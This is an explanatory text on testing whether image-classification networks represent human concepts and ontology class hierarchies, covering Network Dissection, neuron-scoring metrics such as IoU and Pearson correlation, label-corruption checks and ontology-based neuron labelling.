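# Testing whether vision networks represent the categories of an ontology

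## Concepts, ontologies and the inside of a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a judgement about it, such as the name of the main object or a set of boxes around the people in a street. It computes this output through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but training sets the numbers used in them, so nobody knows in advance what any part of the finished network responds to. Since about 2017, researchers have tested whether the inner layers contain categories that people use, such as pedestrian, wheel or striped, by comparing the numbers the layers compute for each image with the image's labels. An ontology supplies such labels and rules about how they relate, for example that every car is a vehicle. These rules allow researchers to test a whole scheme of categories as well as single ones.

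### From pixels to activations

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer of a network takes a small patch of that grid, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is an activation, which is the number that a part of a network outputs for a given image or image region. The next layer does the same with the first layer's activations, and so on up to the output. During training, a program compares the output with the correct label for each image and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

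A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, applies the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron is one output channel of a layer (researchers also write "unit", "filter" or "channel"), and it produces a grid of activations, one for each position. A layer with 512 neurons and a 14 by 14 grid outputs 512 numbers at each of 196 positions, and the upper left of the grid corresponds to the upper left of the picture. A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, which every layer updates with information from the other tokens. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects activations per grid position in a convolutional network and per token in a transformer. A token is less closely tied to its place in the image than a grid position is, so it is harder to say where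 in the picture a transformer has detected something.

Deeper layers respond to more complex things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons and takes its examples from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The network's early neurons responded to edges and to curves at particular angles, and its later ones to wheels, floppy ears and dog heads. The paper also traces how later neurons are built from earlier ones. A car neuron fairly late in the network drew on window neurons in the upper part of its patch of the image and on wheel neurons in the lower part, so its activation was high where a picture showed windows above wheels.

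A single neuron is not always the right thing to examine. If information about pedestrians is spread thinly across forty neurons, none of them will track pedestrians well, but a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, can. The activation along a direction is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. For example, if a layer of three neurons has activations (2, 0, 1) at one position, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A single neuron is the special case with all the weight in one place, such as (1, 0, 0). This is why *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes single neurons as easy to read but often too simple, and vectors with a weight for every neuron as the standard choice. Researchers obtain such vectors by training probes, small models that predict a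 concept from the activations of an unchanged network.

A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, that may stand for one concept. Researchers usually find features without labels by training a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Olah and colleagues also use the term for single neurons.

### Why one neuron may respond to several things

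One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are easy to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more examples from a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues, who examined another classifier, ResNet50. One neuron near its output responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Bağcı and colleagues show a neuron with a similar mixture of responses in the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer.

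A neuron's activation comes from a sum, so the same total can arise from whiskers in one image and headlights in another. To separate such cases, Bağcı and colleagues take the image regions that activate a neuron most, compute how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed (its activation times the connecting weight), and group the regions with similar contributions. They then split the neuron into one subunit per group, so that the subunits still add up to the original neuron. In their DINOv2 example, each subunit's images have much more in common than the original neuron's.

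Researchers disagree about why training produces such neurons. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network stores more features than it has neurons, which they called superposition. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly so. Features that seldom occur together, such as cars and dogs, can therefore share neurons with little confusion. Their evidence was the car neuron with its windows and wheels. The next layer had no pure car neuron, and the car signal went into several neurons that mostly responded to dogs.

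Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, has since rejected this account. If cars were stored in that combination of dog neurons, something later in the network would have to use it, and Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that nothing does. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to flaws in its architecture, and holds that a neuron mostly grows by taking in neighbouring things. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. The cat-and-car neuron now appears to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had considered a shared shape in 2020 and ruled it out, because images optimised to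 excite the neuron showed eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. The mixing may also have several causes. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) lists noise during training and certain penalties that engineers add to the training objective. The amount of mixing also depends on what one measures. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons in language models contribute to the output, rather than what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of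 sampled cases or fewer.

When testing a network against an ontology, whether a neuron responds to more than one thing matters more than why it does. In an ordinarily trained InceptionV1 or ResNet50, a neuron that activates strongly on pedestrians may also activate strongly on something else, and the images that activate it most will not always reveal this on their own.

### Ontologies and class hierarchies

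A concept is a category or property that people can name and label in images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes concepts with no natural human description. A test that starts from a human vocabulary will miss those concepts, even if the network depends on them heavily.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations, with rules that connect them. Lee and colleagues define a concept as a predicate with one argument, such as Pedestrian(x), which is true or false of a thing, and a relation as a predicate with two or more arguments, such as IsPartOf(x, y). The rules let us infer some facts from others. For example, because a head is part of a person, the presence of a head implies the presence of a person.

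Consider a small ontology of traffic:

- road user
  - pedestrian (has a head, arms and legs)
  - cyclist
  - motor vehicle
    - car
    - truck
    - bus

The indented part is a class hierarchy, which shows which classes are kinds of others. Each step is a rule of the form "for every x, if Car(x) then MotorVehicle(x)", and together the rules imply that every car is also a road user. Classes on the same level exclude one another, so nothing is both a car and a bus. The parts of the pedestrian belong to the ontology but not to the class hierarchy, because a leg is not a kind of pedestrian.

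Such rules describe things in the world, which may be only partly visible in an image. A pedestrian behind a parked van still has legs, so detecting the pedestrian but no legs is consistent with the rules. The rule about parts also doesn't hold in reverse. Cyclists have heads too, so a head in the image implies a person but not necessarily a pedestrian.

For larger class hierarchies, researchers often use WordNet, a lexical database of English. It groups words with the same meaning into more than 100,000 synonym sets and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train InceptionV1 and ResNet50, takes its classes from WordNet, so each class has a place in the hierarchy.

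WordNet sorts animals roughly as a zoologist would, but other arrangements are just as legitimate. Lee and colleagues observe that grouping dog and cat under pet makes it easier to predict that they will appear alongside people. They also compare part of WordNet with a hierarchy that other researchers had extracted from the last layer of ResNet10, a small image classifier, by clustering its concept vectors. That hierarchy grouped concepts by visual similarity, including the similarity of their typical backgrounds. So a mismatch with WordNet need not be a defect, since it may reflect a different scheme that works well enough for the task. A safety engineer would still want to know if that scheme relied on backgrounds.

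### Why a correct output is not enough

A detector may find every pedestrian in a test set and still contain nothing that corresponds to the concept of a pedestrian, because training favours any cue that lowers the error. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could rely on the shapes that define the two classes, on signs that people also use, such as shoelaces, on signs that people ignore, such as fine texture, or on accidents of the dataset, such as the background. Any of these can produce right answers on images from the same collection. In a much-cited example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose training photographs that would lead a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow behind the animal.

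If nearly all the pedestrians in a set of street photographs stand on pavements, a detector could score well by responding to something upright on paving stones and a kerb. It would still score well on new photographs of the same kind, but it would miss a person who has stepped into the road, the pedestrian a car most needs to detect.

Real networks depend on such cues to varying degrees. Freiesleben notes that engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks with good results. This reuse would fail if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to one dataset. But a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can switch a classifier's output from panda to gibbon, which suggests that the classifier relies on patterns people do not use.

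Engineers who must vouch for an automated car need to know which of these they have. Schwalbe (2022), writing at the automotive supplier Continental, stated in *Concept Embedding Analysis* that assessing a network's safety requires access to its internal representation in a form people can interpret. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important measure, but an inspector cannot interpret a list of several million weights. If engineers can locate concepts inside the network, they can check it against common knowledge, such as that eyes usually belong to something that can move. Schwalbe is mainly interested in concepts missing from the output. A pedestrian detector outputs boxes around pedestrians but does not label heads or legs, so only its activations can show whether it distinguishes heads from legs. Heatmaps, a popular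 alternative, mark the pixels that mattered in one image, whereas an assessor needs statements that hold across many images. Any such assessment for the road would also have to check that the network does not mistake a person in an advertisement on the side of a truck for a pedestrian, a problem Lee and colleagues mention.

### Three questions

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active for instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must eliminate or change the concept's role in the prediction. An ontology also specifies how concepts relate to one another, so there are three questions to test, namely whether information about a concept is present in the network, whether it is organised as the ontology specifies, and whether the network uses it.

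Activations contain information about pedestrians if someone with only the activations could tell which images contain a pedestrian. The evidence is that one neuron or a probe can predict the label on images not used for fitting. Those images must also separate the concept from things that usually appear with it. If every pedestrian in them is on a pavement, a perfect score could come from information about pavements.

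Good scores on individual concepts such as pedestrian, car and bus don't show how a network organises them. A researcher also has to check whether the activations that indicate a car also indicate a motor vehicle, whether car and bus resemble each other more than either resembles cyclist, and whether a detected head comes with a detected person. A network might represent car, truck and bus separately, with no shared representation of motor vehicle. It might group cyclists with pedestrians because both have human bodies, or with motor vehicles because both have wheels and keep to the road. Each arrangement could support accurate detection, but only some match the ontology.

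To learn whether the network uses the information, researchers need to intervene by changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output. Freiesleben cites work in which removing apparently meaningful neurons had little or no effect on performance, so a network may contain information that it doesn't use. The results of an intervention can also be ambiguous. If the detector still finds pedestrians after someone has erased the pedestrian direction, it may never have relied on that direction, or it may now be using a second copy of the information. If it fails, the erased neurons may have carried something else that it needed, which is a real possibility because neurons can be polysemantic.

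## Scoring how well a neuron matches a labelled concept

The most direct way to look for a concept in a network is to compare each neuron's activations with human labels for the images. A close match is evidence that a single neuron carries information about the concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this comparison, and several later methods for labelling neurons build on it. These methods score matches differently, and the choice of score matters a great deal for an ontology because some popular scores cannot distinguish a concept from the broader or narrower concepts next to it in a class hierarchy.

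### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

Bau and colleagues first needed images with the location of each concept marked. They merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, annotators had outlined the exact pixels. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one in a black cat's leg is labelled cat, leg and black. An object has 491 examples on average, while a scene has only 38.

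The procedure treats each neuron as if its only job were to mark one concept in the image:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every grid position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed. Every neuron has its own threshold, since some neurons produce much larger numbers than others.
3. Enlarge each activation grid to the size of the image, filling in the values between grid positions by interpolation.
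4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged activation reaches the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
5. Compare this mask with the annotators' mask for each concept and compute the intersection over union (IoU).

The IoU is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count added up over the whole dataset before the division:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

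Here Mₖ(x) is the mask of neuron k on image x, L_c(x) is the annotators' mask for concept c, and the vertical bars denote the number of pixels. The sums run only over images with labels for that kind of concept, because some source collections have, for example, labels for textures but not objects. Suppose a neuron's mask has 3,000 pixels in total, the mask for bus has 5,000, and 1,600 pixels are in both. The union has 3,000 + 5,000 − 1,600 = 6,400 pixels, so the IoU is 1,600 / 6,400 = 0.25.

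Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. The cut-off is well above chance, even though two masks of equal size reach it when they share only about 8 per cent of their pixels. A neuron's mask covers about 0.5 per cent of the dataset, so a mask unrelated to the concept would score below 0.005 on average. The small mask also limits the maximum score. If buses fill 2 per cent of the pixels, a neuron with a mask of 0.5 per cent can't score above 0.25, even if every pixel in its mask lies on a bus.

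This limit can favour labels lower in a class hierarchy. Suppose that cars fill 1 per cent of the pixels and all vehicles, including cars, fill 2 per cent. A neuron whose mask lies entirely on vehicles has an IoU of 0.25 with vehicle. If more than 60 per cent of the mask lies on cars, its IoU with car is higher, so the neuron gets the label car even though nearly 40 per cent of its mask may lie on trucks and buses.

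The activation threshold affects the labels too. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, repeated the labelling with thresholds that let through between 0.25 and 4 per cent of activations. Looser thresholds gave more neurons general labels such as colours and textures. One neuron that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses were both relabelled as detectors of brown. A neuron's label therefore describes its strongest activations, and its weaker ones may correspond to something else. Changing the IoU cut-off mattered less, because it altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

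### Detectors by layer and network

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge descriptions of neurons in AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. They had trained it on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. For each neuron, the workers saw the 15 image patches that activated it most and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection.

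Workers accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues classed 114 of these descriptions as objects, 23 as textures, 21 as scenes, 16 as parts, 12 as colours and 8 as materials. In the first layer, workers accepted a description for 57 of the 96 neurons, of which 36 were colours, 19 textures and only 2 objects. This fits the pattern seen in individual neurons, where later layers respond to more complex things.

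Among the interpretable neurons of the last convolutional layer, workers found 71 per cent of the automatic labels descriptive, against 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, partly because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to. Even 71 per cent is generous, since the workers saw only the patches that activated each neuron most.

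Bau and colleagues then compared networks by counting the distinct concepts with at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. In the extended study, which included an additional network, the order from most to fewest was ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and recognising them helps to identify it. The best detectors, for bus and airplane in ResNet and DenseNet, had IoUs above 0.25.

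These counts favour large networks, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a layer with more neurons has more chances to match something. VGG had the highest count relative to its number of neurons. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, many more concepts had detectors, although accuracy on scenes fell by half a percentage point. Increasing the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few more concepts.

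The training task also had a clear effect. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it had only received grey images as input.

Some detectors did not fit any one label. One neuron in GoogLeNet responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. The first might represent a class higher in an ontology, such as four-legged animal, but white ellipsoids and jets would not form a class in any sensible hierarchy. Network Dissection labels each neuron with the single best-matching word in its list. Later methods allow combinations such as "horse or dog", and some choose the label by reasoning over an ontology.

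### Rotating the activation space

Labelling individual neurons would be pointless if almost any direction in a layer matched some concept. Earlier work had suggested this, after finding that random combinations of neurons looked as interpretable as single neurons. Bau and colleagues tested the idea on the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. They rotated the activation space, replacing the layer's 256 neurons with 256 random directions, all at right angles to one another.

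A rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation restores every activation. Yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and interpretability dropped in both. When they retrained the layers above the rotated one, accuracy reached 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining without a rotation, so the network could use the rotated activations almost equally well.

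Training therefore aligns some concepts with individual neurons far more often than chance would. This justifies looking at neurons, but it doesn't show that they are the best place to look, because the experiment compared them with random directions, not with directions chosen to fit a concept. A low score also doesn't show that information is missing, since the rotated layer had a fifth as many detectors but contained exactly as much information about buses and lamps as before.

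### Other scores, and a worked example

Researchers often have labels for whether each image shows a concept, but no outlines of where it appears. They can still compute an IoU by counting images instead of pixels. A neuron fires on an image if its activation exceeds the threshold. The IoU is the number of images where the neuron fires and the concept appears, divided by the number where the neuron fires, the concept appears, or both.

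Suppose a neuron fires on 200 of 1,000 images, exactly those that show a vehicle. Of these, 150 show a car and the rest show trucks or buses. Another 100 images show pedestrians or cyclists but no vehicle, so 300 images show a road user. The correct label for the neuron is vehicle, because car is too narrow and road user is too broad.

| Score | Definition | Car | Vehicle | Road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
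| Recall | share of the concept's images on which the neuron fires | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Precision | share of the images on which the neuron fires that show the concept | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | share of all images on which firing and label agree | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of other images on which the neuron stays silent | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
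| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| IoU | images with both firing and concept, divided by images with either | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | how closely activations and labels rise and fall together | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Suppose a neuron fires on all cars and trucks and nothing else. The label "car" gets perfect recall because the neuron fires on every car, even though it also fires on trucks. The label "road user" gets perfect precision because everything the neuron fires on is a road user, even though it never fires on pedestrians. Intersection over union (IoU) falls below 1 in both cases, because either kind of mismatch enlarges the union without enlarging the intersection. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (IoU + 1), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

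Pearson correlation doesn't need a threshold. Each image's label is 1 if it shows the concept and 0 otherwise. To compute the correlation, one subtracts the mean from the activations and divides by their standard deviation, does the same for the labels, and averages the product of the two over all images. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Because it depends on how strong each activation is, a neuron that is strongly active on cars and weakly active on trucks correlates better with the label "car" than it would if it were strongly active on both.

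Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on the ranks of the activations and labels, so it depends only on their order. Cosine similarity is calculated like Pearson correlation, but without subtracting the means. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the precision at each level of recall as a threshold moves through its whole range.

### Misses and false alarms in supposed detectors

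Real neurons respond much less neatly than the vehicle neuron, so the scores can disagree badly. Gale, Martin and colleagues compared several scores in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), using a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

Of the 60 images that most activated one neuron, 59 showed monarch butterflies. The collection had 1,241 monarch images, so a threshold admitting only those 60 images gave a recall of only about 5 per cent, and 72 of the monarch images did not activate the neuron at all. Lowering the threshold to the point that best balanced recall against false alarms gave a balanced accuracy of 0.91, but more than 99 per cent of the images above it showed something other than a monarch. Other images outnumbered monarchs by about 580 to 1, so even a small error rate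 on them produced far more false alarms than hits.

Comparing averages can mislead as well. A score that several researchers had used is the neuron's mean activation on a class's images minus its mean on all other images, divided by the sum of the two means. One AlexNet neuron scored 0.81 for both maypole and chainsaw, but orangutan was the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly.

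Gale and colleagues also examined the 49 neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in one layer each of VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet. Their IoUs ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. Gale and colleagues ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks, including 300 from ImageNet's three bus classes, and looked at the 100 that activated each neuron most. The best neuron had 58 buses among its 100, and many had hardly any. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron with the highest IoU for bus had none.

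From this, Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that the dispute is partly about how selective a neuron must be to count as one. Only 0.3 per cent of the photographs were of buses, so 58 in 100 is nearly 200 times the rate expected by chance. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a street scene with a bus in the background may count as a false alarm. The best of these neurons clearly carry information about buses. But an IoU just above 0.04 is weak evidence that a neuron is a bus detector, and someone using such a neuron to find buses would mostly find other things.

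### Corrupting the labels to test the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) investigated which scores are trustworthy. They found that nearly all existing evaluations compute a score from two lists of numbers, the neuron's activation on each input and the concept's label for each input. This holds whether the labels come from annotators, crowdworkers or another model, and whether the inputs are images, pixels or words. Their shared framework, NeuronEval, covers 18 scores and the evaluations of 19 earlier studies, so one can compare the scores directly while holding everything else fixed.

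Their two checks start from a concept that suits the neuron and deliberately damage its labels:

- **Missing labels.** Each positive label has a 50 per cent chance of removal. The concept becomes too narrow, like car for a vehicle neuron.
- **Extra labels.** Random inputs without the concept receive a positive label until the number of positives has roughly doubled. The concept becomes too broad, like road user for a vehicle neuron.

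A sound score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled all scores to a range of 0 to 1 and calculated the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if this share exceeded 90 per cent in both checks, for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

In the example, removing half of the 200 vehicle labels would lower the IoU from 1 to 0.5, but recall would stay at 1 because the neuron still fires on every image that is still labelled. Adding 200 false vehicle labels would also halve the IoU, but precision would stay at 1.

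The real neurons came from eight settings. Two used ImageNet, one testing 1,400 final-layer outputs of a vision transformer, including outputs for broader classes, and the other testing 2,048 neurons near the end of ResNet-50. Two used Places365, a collection of scene photographs, to test neurons in the final layer and a late layer of ResNet-18. Two used CUB200, a set of bird photographs with detailed labels such as wing colour. One of these tested neurons trained to represent 112 such concepts, and the other tested probes for the same concepts. The last two used language models, with common words as concepts.

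The table below shows the averages over the eight settings. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity, which swaps the usual meanings of precision and recall, so the table gives their names for these measures in brackets.

| Score | Fell after removing labels (% of neurons) | Fell after adding labels (% of neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (their "precision") | 45.7 | 99.8 |
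| Precision (their "recall") | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (their "inverse balanced accuracy") | 64.2 | 99.5 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |

Only the last five passed every test. When labels were removed, recall fell for about half of the neurons, as one would expect from a score that changes only by chance. Precision never fell when labels were added, because extra labels can't reduce the number of images that activate the neuron and count as showing the concept. This is a serious problem for a common evaluation in which people look at the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether a label fits. That evaluation measures only precision, so it would accept "animal" for a neuron that responds only to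 dogs.

IoU did worse than its average in one setting, the final layer of the ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where it passed the missing-label check for only about 57 per cent of neurons, against about 99 per cent for Pearson correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues do not explain the gap, but a strict firing threshold could produce it. For example, a neuron that fires on 2 of 100 kitchens and on nothing else has an IoU of 0.02. If half of the kitchen labels are removed and one of the two firing images keeps its label, the IoU barely changes, falling to 1/51, or about 0.0196. If both keep their labels, it doubles to 0.04. For such a neuron, IoU behaves much like recall. Pearson correlation avoids this problem because it also uses the activations on the other 98 kitchens.

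IoU also had an advantage in the two settings with late-layer neurons. Nobody knows the correct concept for such a neuron, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct. IoU's pass rates of close to 100 per cent in these settings are therefore weaker evidence in its favour than they appear.

Random additions and removals only approximate real mistakes, which usually involve a related concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a version of the test that used WordNet, on the vision transformer's final layer. They replaced each of the 1,000 single classes with the smallest class above it, and each of 400 broader classes with the largest class below it. Pearson correlation fell for at least 99.6 per cent of neurons in both cases. IoU fell for 99.8 per cent when the concept was too broad and for 91.6 per cent when it was too narrow. Precision again never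 fell for a broader class. This is the most relevant result for an ontology because it shows that the better scores can usually identify the right level of a class hierarchy, at least where a neuron has a known class to match.

Labels can also be missing by accident. Some researchers produce test images of a concept with an image generator and treat all other images as negatives, although some of these may show the concept too. Annotators may also label a photograph "car" but not "vehicle". A neuron that responds to every vehicle would then get a poor IoU with "vehicle" because of the missing labels. A program can use an ontology's rules to add the label "vehicle" to every image of a car, truck or bus before computing any score.

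### Rare concepts and selective sampling

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. In ImageNet, each class appears in 0.1 per cent of the images. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a minibus and a neuron fires on exactly those 50, so that its IoU and accuracy are both 1. Adding 50 false minibus labels lowers the IoU to 50/100 = 0.5, but lowers accuracy only to 0.999, because firing and label still agree on 49,950 of the 50,000 images.

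If a perfectly matched concept appears in a fraction γ of the images, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by γ, and removing half of them lowers it by γ/2. Both losses approach zero as the concept gets rarer, whereas IoU falls by 0.5 in either case, regardless of γ. Balanced accuracy is also insensitive to missing labels for a rare concept, because the lost positives join a huge group of negatives and hardly change the average. Spearman correlation is flawed because it depends largely on the order of the many images with neither the concept nor a strong activation.

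The results on bird photographs support this explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues used only concepts that appear in at least 5 per cent of those images, and balanced accuracy passed both checks for at least 98 per cent of the neurons. A class in an ontology can never be more common than the class above it, so scores with this weakness become less reliable towards the bottom of the hierarchy.

Looking mainly at images that activate the neuron strongly is one way to deal with rare concepts, but it can make a score less sensitive to added labels. Some studies of language models compute correlations on a sample made up half of top-activating inputs and half of random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 of each, Pearson correlation, which otherwise passed both checks easily, fell for only 60 per cent of neurons after they added labels.

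If a concept appears in 0.1 per cent of images and the researchers double the number of images labelled with it, about 0.1 per cent of the other images receive a false label. A random sample of 25 contains at least one of these about 2.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise the false labels do not affect the score. In simulations with concepts of this frequency, the score fell in 2.7 per cent of trials. A sample dominated by strong activations therefore hides labels that are too broad, for the same reason that precision does.

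Labelling every image is rarely practical. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three crowdworkers check one label for one neuron on a full dataset costs about $600. They instead sample informative images more often and give them less weight to correct for this. To find these images, they use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, and look for cases where the activation and the likely presence of the concept would contribute most to the correlation. An image that is 50 times more likely to be sampled than under random selection gets one fiftieth of the weight. This method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

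Mistakes by the workers also matter more when a concept is rare. The workers in that study were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images showed a minibus and one worker labelled each image, about 6,500 images would be wrongly marked as showing one. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimate, so that a single vote for a minibus has little effect when SigLIP considers a minibus unlikely.

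### Recommended scores and what real neurons reach

To make the final choice among scores, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested them on neurons with a known correct label, such as the outputs of a classifier. They computed each score for every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs received the highest scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Averaged over ten settings, the result was 0.88 for Pearson correlation, 0.87 for cosine similarity, 0.84 for AUPRC, 0.81 for IoU and only 0.09 for Spearman correlation.

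They recommend using only scores that pass both checks, of which Pearson correlation does best overall. Cosine similarity does nearly as well, but its result on this test dropped from about 0.9 to below 0.05 when they added 1 to all activations of a set of neurons, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to. Pearson correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the mean. They stress that passing the checks is a minimum requirement. Outputs with known labels may also differ systematically from the hidden neurons that researchers most want to understand.

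Researchers have not agreed on which scores to use, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (March 2026), a method for naming neurons, illustrates the difficulty. For the final layer, it compares the wording of each proposed name with the true class label. Neurons in the layer before have no true labels, so it uses a mean activation rate instead, which measures whether a neuron's behaviour is consistent with its description.

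The labels of hidden neurons fit rather loosely when measured with a sound score. In the crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. The average correlation between a neuron and its label ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the method. Crowdworker errors probably lowered these figures, but with automatic labels from SigLIP, the best single-concept method still reached only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on the vision transformer. Many of the neuron labels name something the neuron responds to, but few describe its behaviour across all images.

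Network Dissection did even worse in the automatic comparison, with 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.03 for the transformer, probably because both networks had learned ImageNet's classes, many of them animal species, and Broden lacks words for these. The transformer comparison was also somewhat unfair to Network Dissection because each neuron had only one activation for the whole image, so there was no mask to compare with the annotators' masks.

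The choice of labelled images can change a neuron's label completely. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports running Network Dissection on the same network with ADE20k and with Pascal, two of the datasets that Broden draws on. Of 123 neurons with strong activations on either, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 exceeded an IoU of 0.04 with both labels, so neurons that respond to two unrelated things probably explain few of these differences. Getting the same label from two datasets is therefore much better evidence that a neuron matches a concept than a high score on one.

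Even a perfect score shows only that the neuron's activity coincides with the concept in the images tested. Zhou and colleagues followed individual neurons during training and found one that detected roads before it detected cars. If cars and roads always appear together, labels for whole images can't be used to distinguish these two stages. Outlines help because a car and the road beneath it occupy different pixels. But neither kind of label shows whether the network relies on the neuron for its output.

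## Naming neurons by reasoning over an ontology

Network Dissection can only name neurons from its list of labels, so it can't call a neuron a vehicle detector if annotators wrote only "car", "truck" and "bus". With an ontology, a program can also consider general names that no annotator used, and combinations of classes such as "contains a road and a car". Massidda and Bacciu's *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* uses an ontology to add general labels to a dataset before scoring neurons. Concept Induction instead searches an ontology for a description of the images that activate a neuron.

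### Adding general classes to a labelled dataset

Massidda and Bacciu started from Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, and matched its 672 object labels to entries in WordNet. They used WordNet's "is a kind of" links to compute masks for more general concepts. The mask for a general concept is the union of the masks for the concepts under it, so every pixel in the mask for cat or dog is also in the mask for animal. This raised the number of concepts to 1,177 without new annotation.

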